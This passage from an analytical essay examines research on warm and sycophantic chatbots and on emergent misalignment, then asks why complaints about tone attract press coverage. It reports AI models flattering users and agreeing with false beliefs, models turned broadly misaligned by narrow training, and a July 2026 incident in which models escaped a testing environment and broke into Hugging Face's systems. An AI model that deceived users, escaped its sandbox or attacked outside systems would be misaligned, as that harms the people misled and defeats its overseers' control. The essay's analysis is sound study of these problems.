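Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length only lowered the estimated increase in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.

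The most informative check was to train three of the models, GPT-4o, Qwen and the larger Llama, to be colder. The researchers fine-tuned them on the same ShareGPT replies, rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. If fine-tuning itself caused the errors, the cold models should have made more of them too. Their error rates instead ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. In 79% of the conditions tested, the cold model made significantly fewer errors than the warm one.

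Warm and cold replies may still differ in more than warmth. GPT-4o rewrote the replies, and the researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals. If GPT-4o sometimes turned "That's false" into "That's an interesting idea", the models would have learned the softer content from their training examples. The experiment would then show that it is hard to make a reply warmer without changing its content, which would be almost as much of a problem for developers as the paper's own conclusion.

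Ibrahim and colleagues also tested three of the models without training them, using a system prompt that told them to be warm. Accuracy fell again, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. They were largest when the user stated a false belief, reaching 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama. This is relevant to ChatGPT's warmth control, though OpenAI may not implement it as a simple instruction.

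All five models date from 2024. Developers now use more elaborate training, which may reward accuracy and friendliness together, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a flagship model from 2026. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that messages combining a factual question with a personal disclosure may be rare in practice. But many small companies that sell companion chatbots probably adapt existing models roughly as the experiment did.

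Cheng and colleagues' finding that warm wording did not alter readers' judgements doesn't contradict this, because the warm replies in their study gave the same verdicts as the neutral ones.

### A challenge from smaller models

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the damage comes mainly from the training data. Most ShareGPT conversations run over several turns, while the tests use single questions. Training on multi-turn conversations may therefore make a model worse at answering single questions, whatever its tone.

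To check, they fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

| Test and model | Right before training | After original replies | After warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions: Llama | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Misconceptions: Qwen | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Misconceptions: DeepSeek | 73% | 70% | 71% |
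| Trivia: Llama | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Trivia: Qwen | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| Trivia: DeepSeek | 49% | 35% | 44% |

In four of the six rows, training on the original replies lowered accuracy at least as much as training on warm ones, so most of the accuracy these models lost had little to do with warmth.

This is a good reason to distrust any warmth experiment that lacks a comparison group, but Ibrahim and colleagues had one. They trained cold models on the same conversations, and those models mostly kept their accuracy. The two results may differ because of model size. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions only of GPT-4o and models with at least 32 billion parameters, and only the smallest model they studied lost general knowledge. Almost any extra training may degrade small models but not larger ones, which would make the effect of warmth clearer in larger models. Testing this would require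 both kinds of comparison on the same large model.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results suggest that warmth does matter. When they told GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Prompting involves no training, so forgetting cannot explain the drop. When they asked for warmth only in response to emotional content, it got its best trivia score of any prompt they tried. But the effects varied with the model and the task. The instruction to be warm in every reply raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to about 65%, probably because the longer prompt led it to reason, but halved its medical reasoning score.

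In another experiment, Shi and colleagues built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. They trained one set of models to use a warm tone for everything and another to use a tone suited to each task: direct for mathematics, firm where users pressed a mistaken opinion, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Neither set lost much factual accuracy. But a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, gave a different result.

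| Share of honest answers | Before training | Warm everywhere | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models. The test has only 125 items, so Qwen's fall could be chance, but Llama's is too large for that. The pattern is not reliable, because after the ShareGPT training the warm models scored higher on this test than those trained on the original replies. The "firm" examples probably also taught the model to stand by a correct answer, which is a change in content as well as tone.

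The paper's abstract says "Warmth is not the root cause", but its discussion of the ShareGPT results more cautiously lists both the data and the choice of tone as causes, which fits the evidence better.

### Warmth that comes with disagreement

The effect of warmth training may depend on what else the training examples contain. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that ordinary warmth training made some small models more willing to answer harmful requests, a problem that Ibrahim and colleagues had not seen. Cheung and Yang then rewrote the training conversations so that the users were blunt and sceptical and the assistant stayed friendly while calming things down. Models trained on these conversations became warmer, and they refused harmful requests more reliably than models given ordinary warmth training.

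If every friendly reply in the training data goes to a contented user whom the assistant has no reason to contradict, the model has no examples of friendly disagreement to learn from. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples from people who are good at being both warm and honest, such as skilled therapists, but they leave open whether that would preserve both qualities.

Developers who try this will need a test that distinguishes friendliness from undue agreement. *FIGS* (2026) tests for this with pairs of replies that have the same warm opening and reasoning but different conclusions. In each pair, one reply follows the evidence and the other sides with the user. *FIGS* also shows that an existing scoring method flags some replies as sycophantic when they are only kind. One such reply sympathizes with a recruiter in "an awkward spot", then tells them that promising someone a job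 without a written offer "created real harm". A developer who trained against that score would teach the model to be cold. Ibrahim and colleagues' main results avoid this problem because they count wrong answers to factual questions.

### Praise and agreement inside a model

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* looks for the same separation in a model's internal workings. As a language model processes text, it represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. The researchers collected these lists for replies with some behaviour, such as praise, and for replies without it. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

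direction for praise = average with praise − average without praise

They did the same for agreement with false claims and for agreement with true ones. They could then compare the directions using the cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the early layers, the directions for agreeing with a true claim and agreeing with a false one were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 of the main model, a version of Qwen3, then rose somewhat after layer 30. So when a model tells one user that 18 − 12 is 6 and agrees with another who believes it is 5, the two answers look alike but come from different internal states. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout, with a cosine below 0.2.

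Different directions could still work together, so the researchers intervened. While the model was writing, they added a multiple of one direction to its internal numbers:

new state = old state + strength × direction

Adding the direction for praise made the model praise more but hardly changed how often it agreed with false claims. Adding the direction for false agreement made it agree with false claims more often without making it gush. Two smaller models behaved similarly.

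The test used simple sums and facts, with praise as blunt as "You are fantastic". The researchers also found the separation in harder conversations. The result doesn't show that ordinary training keeps praise and agreement separate. If the flattering answers that get high scores often agree with the user too, reinforcement learning can strengthen both. The researchers also didn't test warmth, which may be closer to agreement than praise is.

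Other work suggests that tone and content depend on some of the same mechanisms inside a model. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) finds a direction for arousal, meaning how excited rather than calm an emotion is. Increasing it made models agree more with users' opinions and refuse fewer harmful requests. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used directions that represent general roles and were not derived from examples of sycophancy. Pushing two models towards critical roles made them agree less. A developer who wanted only a livelier or more critical character might therefore also change how often the model agrees with users or complies with their requests.

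### When odd tastes lead to bad conduct

The effects of training spread more strangely in emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow kind of material makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers discovered this in early 2025 by training a model to write insecure code, according to *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on harmless answers to open questions about music, architecture and other matters of taste. The answers expressed unpopular preferences. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to a standard set of unrelated questions 15.9% of the time on average. Training on popular preferences, stated just as strongly, produced notably fewer misaligned answers. The same pattern appeared in a Qwen model.

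Liking ugly buildings is clearly a matter of taste, so this seems to be strong evidence that taste and values are connected inside a model. One proposed explanation is that the model learns what sort of speaker would give such answers. In human writing, someone who lists perverse preferences may be trying to provoke, and might also give shocking answers about politics or violence. The researcher Owain Evans describes a more extreme case in an interview with Qureshi. His team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical facts, such as someone's favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify itself as him.

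A commenter on Woodruff's post asked whether the model had become evil or had only learned to say unpopular things, some of which would count as misaligned. Distinguishing the two explanations would require asking the model questions to which the decent answer is unpopular.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the experiment on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where 5.88% of the coherent answers were misaligned. Training on crude jokes about excrement gave 4.52%. They treat these figures as a baseline for what any unusual but harmless training might do, because it can weaken a model's earlier safety training without giving it a sinister character. When they rescored the same answers, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model judged them and the treatment of borderline scores. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not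 All Misalignment Is Alike*, similarly warn that a loss of ability can be counted as misalignment in the usual tests.

The effect therefore holds up when experiments are repeated, but its size is uncertain and its cause is disputed. OpenAI's research gives some reassurance about ordinary changes of style. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on bad advice became broadly misaligned, while models trained on matching good advice did not. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment. Teaching a model to use shorter sentences while still answering well is much more like training it on the good advice than training it on the ugly buildings.

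Habits learned in one setting may spread because a general habit is easier to learn than one limited to that setting. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that learning to misbehave in general is more stable and more efficient. Something similar may have happened with the goblins, since "mention goblins" is a simpler lesson than "mention goblins only when the Nerdy prompt is present".

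### How suspicious to be of an odd style

A stylistic oddity is evidence of a deeper fault only if it is more common in faulty models than in sound ones. Suppose a developer makes 100 updates, and five of them have a serious fault in honesty or values. A noticeable new tic accompanies three of the five, and also 19 of the 95 sound updates, because training produces harmless tics too. Of the 22 updates with a tic, three are faulty:

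3 ÷ 22 ≈ 14%

Seeing the tic raises the estimated chance that the update is faulty from 5% to 14%. That is enough to justify an afternoon of testing, but not to withdraw the update. The absence of a tic doesn't rule out a fault, because two of the 78 updates without one are also faulty.

The kind of oddity matters more than how annoying it is. A new habit of mentioning goblins probably appears about as often in honest models as in dishonest ones. Gushing, sudden familiarity and unprompted reassurance are more suspicious, because rewarding a model for pleasing people can produce both these habits and undue agreement. If such a change accompanied three of the five faulty updates and five of the sound ones, an update with that change would have a 3 in 8 chance of being faulty, or about 38%. The testers who thought that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off in April 2025 had noticed a change of this kind.

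General knowledge and refusals stayed mostly the same in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models, so a developer who checked only those would have found little wrong. Errors were most frequent when users sounded sad or stated a false belief. A developer can therefore add a sad sentence or a wrong guess to a few hundred factual questions and compare the new model's answers with the old one's. If the new model is as accurate as the old one, any remaining complaints about its tone are probably about taste. If it is less accurate, toning down the friendliness in the system prompt may reduce the complaints but leave the model just as likely to give sad users false answers, such as that coughing helps a heart attack.

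## Why complaints about tone get so much publicity

ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" made the news, although it did no harm. Such stories suggest that trivial faults in chatbots get more publicity than they deserve. This is true of complaints about tone in general only if the news covers them widely, the faults are less serious than others that get less coverage, and the number of people affected does not by itself explain the difference in coverage.

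A default tone reaches everyone who uses the product, so the number of people affected matters. Suppose a chatbot's habit irritates 100 million people and leads to 500 news articles, while its bad advice causes 1,000 people to stop taking a medicine they need and leads to 50 articles. Whether the habit gets too much coverage depends on how many people would have to be irritated for the harm to equal that of one person stopping the medicine.

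| One person who stops the medicine counts as much as | Articles on the habit, per million units of harm | Articles on the bad advice, per million units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 irritated people | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 irritated people | 5 | 0.5 |

The coverage is exactly in proportion with the lower weight, and ten times the habit's share with the higher one. Some people would refuse to add up irritations at all, and they would consider almost any coverage of the habit too much.

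### What the news covers

Nobody seems to have compared how much the news covers complaints about tone with how serious the faults are. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) come closest to counting the coverage. They collected 31,252 articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They then used GPT-4o to pick out 12,385 that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven kinds of risk.

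Depending on the country, 25% to 45% of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, and 31% to 39% covered malicious use. Only 9.3% covered over-reliance on AI, unsafe use or the loss of human agency, the lowest share for any category. Tone had no category of its own, so an article about a fawning chatbot might have been counted under over-reliance or misinformation, or excluded because GPT-4o did not classify it as describing harm.

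These figures don't support the idea that complaints about tone dominate the news about AI's faults, but they end six months before the flattering GPT-4o update. They do cover the period of Gemini's historical pictures, which Allaham and colleagues mention under discrimination and toxicity. That category appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets, compared with 20.2% of American articles overall. So some readers consider the Gemini story a fuss about default pictures while others consider it news about discrimination, and they will disagree about whether it got too much space.

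One of the best-known cases also contradicts the assumption that the faults are minor. Willison (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025) called the April 2025 flattery "a big story" and said that several journalists had already contacted him about it. OpenAI itself linked the update's behaviour to mental health risks, so this was a serious fault that got publicity. Without such cases, the claim depends on stories like the goblins and "you're not broken", and nobody has counted the articles about those.

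Coverage of other dangers gives some reason to expect a mismatch between publicity and harm. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the number of deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with how often the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website mentioned each cause. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed only 16 people that year. The three outlets made similar choices despite their different politics.

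Coverage of AI therefore probably doesn't match the severity of its faults. The comparison suggests that news outlets favour rare, dramatic events over common, gradual ones. But murder and terrorism are serious, so it gives little reason to think that outlets favour small faults over large ones.

### What incident databases can and can't settle

Several projects collect reports of harm involving AI, and their records seem to offer a way to test the claim. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The MIT AI Incident Tracker has rated the severity of about 1,500 incidents on ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and invasion of privacy, according to *Measuring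 AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026). It also has fields for the number of people involved. In principle, a researcher could compare the severity ratings with the number of articles about each incident.

The number of articles is hard to establish. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, each with 1 to 58 reports. They warn that these numbers don't measure media attention, because often a single prolific volunteer submits many of an incident's reports. One volunteer described stopping the search when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when time ran out. The severity ratings cover ten kinds of harm, but not irritation, flattery or emotional dependence.

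A more basic problem is that incidents usually enter these databases because the news has already reported them. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass, from someone noticing the harm to an editor accepting the report. In their examples, a shocking answer from an American chatbot is likely to pass if it goes viral and prompts a statement from the company, while a credit-scoring system in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people in certain postcodes probably won't. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, similarly warns that dependence and subtle persuasion rarely produce an event that anyone can report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

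These filters can reverse the result of a comparison. In this invented example, only a few trivial faults are funny enough to reach the news, but those few get a lot of coverage.

| | Number of faults | Number that reach the news | Articles about each of those | Average articles over all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 100 | 5 | 40 | 2 |
| Grave | 100 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

Over all 200 faults, grave ones get two and a half times as many articles as trivial ones, but a researcher who looked only at the faults in the news would find that trivial ones get four times as many as grave ones.

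Counting incidents instead of articles wouldn't solve the problem. Mengesha and colleagues used software to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. They estimated that these entries involved between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six entries were about individual people, so nearly the whole estimate came from the other six, which were safety tests and accounts of wider patterns. A simple count would give an account of a wider pattern the same weight as an entry about a security robot that collided with a toddler.

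Search interest is no easier to interpret. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) sensibly uses Google Trends to help separate real changes in risk from bursts of public attention. But searches can change for no known reason. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* describes how searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" rose suddenly on 5 June 2025 and fell just as suddenly on 2 August, and asks readers why. A jump in searches for "ChatGPT goblins" would have an obvious cause, but it wouldn't show whether people were worried or amused.

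The available evidence therefore shows that publicity is a poor guide to how serious a complaint is, but it doesn't establish that complaints about tone get more publicity than other, similarly serious complaints.

### Why a fault of tone is easy to report

Some complaints about tone spread widely, and one plausible reason among several is that anyone with an account can look for the fault. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines how Reddit users caught ChatGPT flattering them. The users noticed stock superlatives, compared one release with another, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. Some pretended to be a different person to see whether the verdict changed, an informal version of the reversal test. A reporter could repeat any of these checks in a few minutes, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues needed a large experiment to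 show that warmth training increased errors.

Readers can judge the evidence in a screenshot at a glance. Willison's favourite example came from a Reddit user who proposed selling excrement on a stick. GPT-4o called the idea "genius", and the user reported that it had recommended investing $30,000. Willison also linked to the prompt. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes another user, who invented a story about diverting a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing several animals. Both users seem to have wanted an absurd answer. Their screenshots are good evidence that the model would praise almost anything, but they don't show that anyone believed the praise.

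Readers also need no expertise to see what is wrong with praising either idea. In *Parkinson's Law* (1957), C. Northcote Parkinson imagined a committee that approves a nuclear reactor in two and a half minutes because hardly anyone understands it, then spends 45 minutes on a bicycle shed, about which everyone has an opinion. His "law of triviality" fits the goblins well, since far more people can judge a metaphor than a reward signal. The comparison is imperfect because Parkinson's committee members want to look as if they are contributing, while newspaper readers can skip the story.

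Emotion probably also helps these complaints spread. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2012) found that New York Times articles were more likely to be among the most emailed if they provoked awe, anger or anxiety, and less likely if they provoked sadness. Users who felt that ChatGPT was treating them like children were angry. The goblins were funny enough that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked about them on X, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, and Engadget's writer wanted to keep them.

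Novelty also attracts publicity. Our World in Data gives the lack of it as one reason why the news neglects heart disease. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so tomorrow's headline would be the same as today's. The GPT-4o update, by contrast, changed a familiar product within two days. The same amount of flattery, introduced gradually over two years, would probably have attracted much less attention.

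We can't tell from the famous cases which of these explanations matters most, because nearly all of the explanations fit them. The goblins, for example, were easy to find, easy to judge, funny and new. A better test would be a fault that got heavy coverage despite having few of these features.

### The safety incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a controlled testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) called the disclosure "terrifying" and asked whether it would lead to regulation. In India, Open Magazine's *The Runaway Code* treated the incident as support for people who had long predicted an AI catastrophe. The OECD monitor's entry, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026),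 mentions an investigation by the state of Alabama.

Outsiders couldn't see or reproduce this fault, and no screenshot could prove it. About a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, neither company had given its exact date, and OpenAI's president was avoiding journalists' questions, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Few readers had the expertise to judge the technical details. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests, so the public couldn't try that model either.

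Concreteness may explain the coverage of the July incident better than the law of triviality, which would predict little interest in such technical matters. Someone who knows nothing about AI can understand and repeat a story about software that escaped from a test and broke into another company. The goblins were concrete in a different way, because readers could picture the odd word in an answer.

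Other cases partly support this explanation. Richards and colleagues found that three incidents had far more reports and public responses than the rest: fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey high school, Sports Illustrated's alleged use of invented authors, and Gemini's historical pictures. Only the last resembles the complaints discussed here, and the first is clearly serious.

| Case | Was the fault minor? | Could outsiders reproduce it? | Was there a specific event or example? | Reaction |
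|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's goblins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Press coverage and jokes |
| Gemini's historical pictures | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Public controversy |
| Fake nudes at a New Jersey school | No | No | Yes | Public controversy and proposed laws |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No | No | Yes | International coverage |
| Wrongful arrests involving AI | No | No | Yes | Almost no recorded response |
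| Gradual dependence on a chatbot | No | No | Usually not | Few reportable events |

The wrongful arrests are an exception. Each had a victim and a date, but Richards and colleagues found almost no recorded responses to incidents in which governments' use of AI harmed the public. The arrests did appear in the press, so this finding reflects public reaction rather than coverage. Still, a concrete story doesn't seem to be enough to get a reaction if it involves people the public cares less about or is no longer new.

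Dependence on a chatbot can also become news when it has an identifiable victim. Mengesha and colleagues mention several high-profile stories, published from 2024 onwards, about people, many of them teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, often over thousands of messages. Although the conversations had gone on for months, there was no event to report until someone died.

Opinion polls provide weaker evidence about attention. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 Americans that ended on 20 September 2026, in which 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A slowdown is a fairly abstract policy proposal, so this result counts somewhat against concreteness as an explanation for attention, although the fame of the people calling for it may also have played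 a part. The article's poll figures don't show how many people had heard of the goblins.

A later poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans about possible consequences of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Hacking is more concrete and had just happened, but people may also have had good reasons to think it more likely. People can evidently also worry about something that gets few headlines, since 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. That loss is gradual, hard to photograph and close to the category that Allaham and colleagues found least in the news.

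Concreteness explains the publicity in these cases better than triviality does, because it fits both the goblins and the break-in. But six cases chosen by hand can't prove a general rule. The break-in may have drawn coverage because it was serious, and news outlets may cover both serious and funny stories while neglecting dull ones.

### Faults that please people

Publicity about tone usually begins with someone who is annoyed. That leaves out faults that people enjoy.

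| | Harmful | Mostly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Annoying | The GPT-4o update, for users who noticed the flattery | Goblins in answers about software |
| Pleasing | An agreeable chatbot that misleads a beginner | A cheerful and correct answer about pasta, for someone who likes cheerfulness |

Harmful answers that please the user are a problem because the user is the person best placed to report them and the least likely to see anything wrong.

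*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studies how sycophantic models mislead novices who are trying to solve problems. Two participants said that a positive, helpful tone encouraged them to ask questions. One of them, who had used the less sycophantic of the study's chatbots, compared it to a scientist and said GPT-4o was friendlier. The researchers were alarmed by how much participants trusted chatbots, especially those who saw no need to check the answers they got in everyday life. Beginners who don't check an answer won't find its mistakes, so they won't post complaints about them.

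*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that only about 1.4% of the material on sycophancy in the Reddit discussions it examined concerned addiction or dependence. Two of its examples came from people worried about someone else's apparent dependence. One described a partner who used ChatGPT for everything in daily life, and the other described a friend who had become isolated.

The 1.4% figure doesn't measure the share of users with the problem, or even the problem's share of all the harm from sycophancy. If people worried about dependence were only a tenth as likely to post as people with other complaints, the true share of such worries would be about 12%. Nobody knows the real ratio, and people worried about dependence may even be more likely to post, since a frightening story about a friend may be more tempting to tell than a complaint about compliments.

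Differences in complaint rates can distort a developer's priorities even when two faults are equally common. Suppose an annoying fault and a pleasing one each affect 10,000 users. If 5% of those affected complain about the annoying fault and 0.1% about the pleasing one, the developer receives 500 complaints about the first and 10 about the second. A team that divided 100 days of work in proportion to complaints would spend about 98 of them on the annoying fault.

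### Whether the publicity helps

Complaints about tone are a convenient way to find faults, because users make them for free and a developer can often check them quickly. Such complaints eventually led OpenAI to the reward signal behind the goblins. Engadget reports that OpenAI also developed new tools for auditing and fixing its models' behaviour, which could help with faults more serious than word choice.

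But complaints, not the news coverage of the goblins, led OpenAI to that signal. According to Gizmodo, the company traced the problem in an internal analysis after the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Most of the attention came in late April, when people discovered the instruction about goblins in Codex. OpenAI published its explanation that week, apparently in response to the publicity.

Richards and colleagues judged only five of the 163 reports tagged as responses in the AI Incident Database to be proper official responses, and those five contained nothing specific about what the company had learned. OpenAI's accounts of the goblins and the flattering update were much more informative. A company may find it easier to be candid about a comic fault than about one that could lead to lawsuits, although OpenAI also promised a technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face.

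Publicity can also push developers towards superficial repairs. A screenshot shows the symptom, so a story loses its evidence once nobody can reproduce the screenshot. A company in a greater hurry than OpenAI might have told Codex not to mention goblins and left the reward in place. The same shortcut would be worse with flattery, because stopping a chatbot from saying "genius" and "brilliant" could satisfy the people posting screenshots even if it still agreed with users too readily.

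There is no evidence that stories about tone generally take space from more serious ones, though they may on a particular day, since a front page has limited room. Engadget and Gizmodo covered the goblin story in April 2026, and the break-in at Hugging Face still became international news in July.

Publicity probably does more good than harm when it makes a developer look for the cause of a complaint, but it does harm when the developer aims to make the complaints stop. It is unlikely to reveal faults that people enjoy, so developers need to test for those before anyone objects. They could also make it easier to report a worry about someone else's chatbot use, since a partner or friend may notice a user's dependence first.
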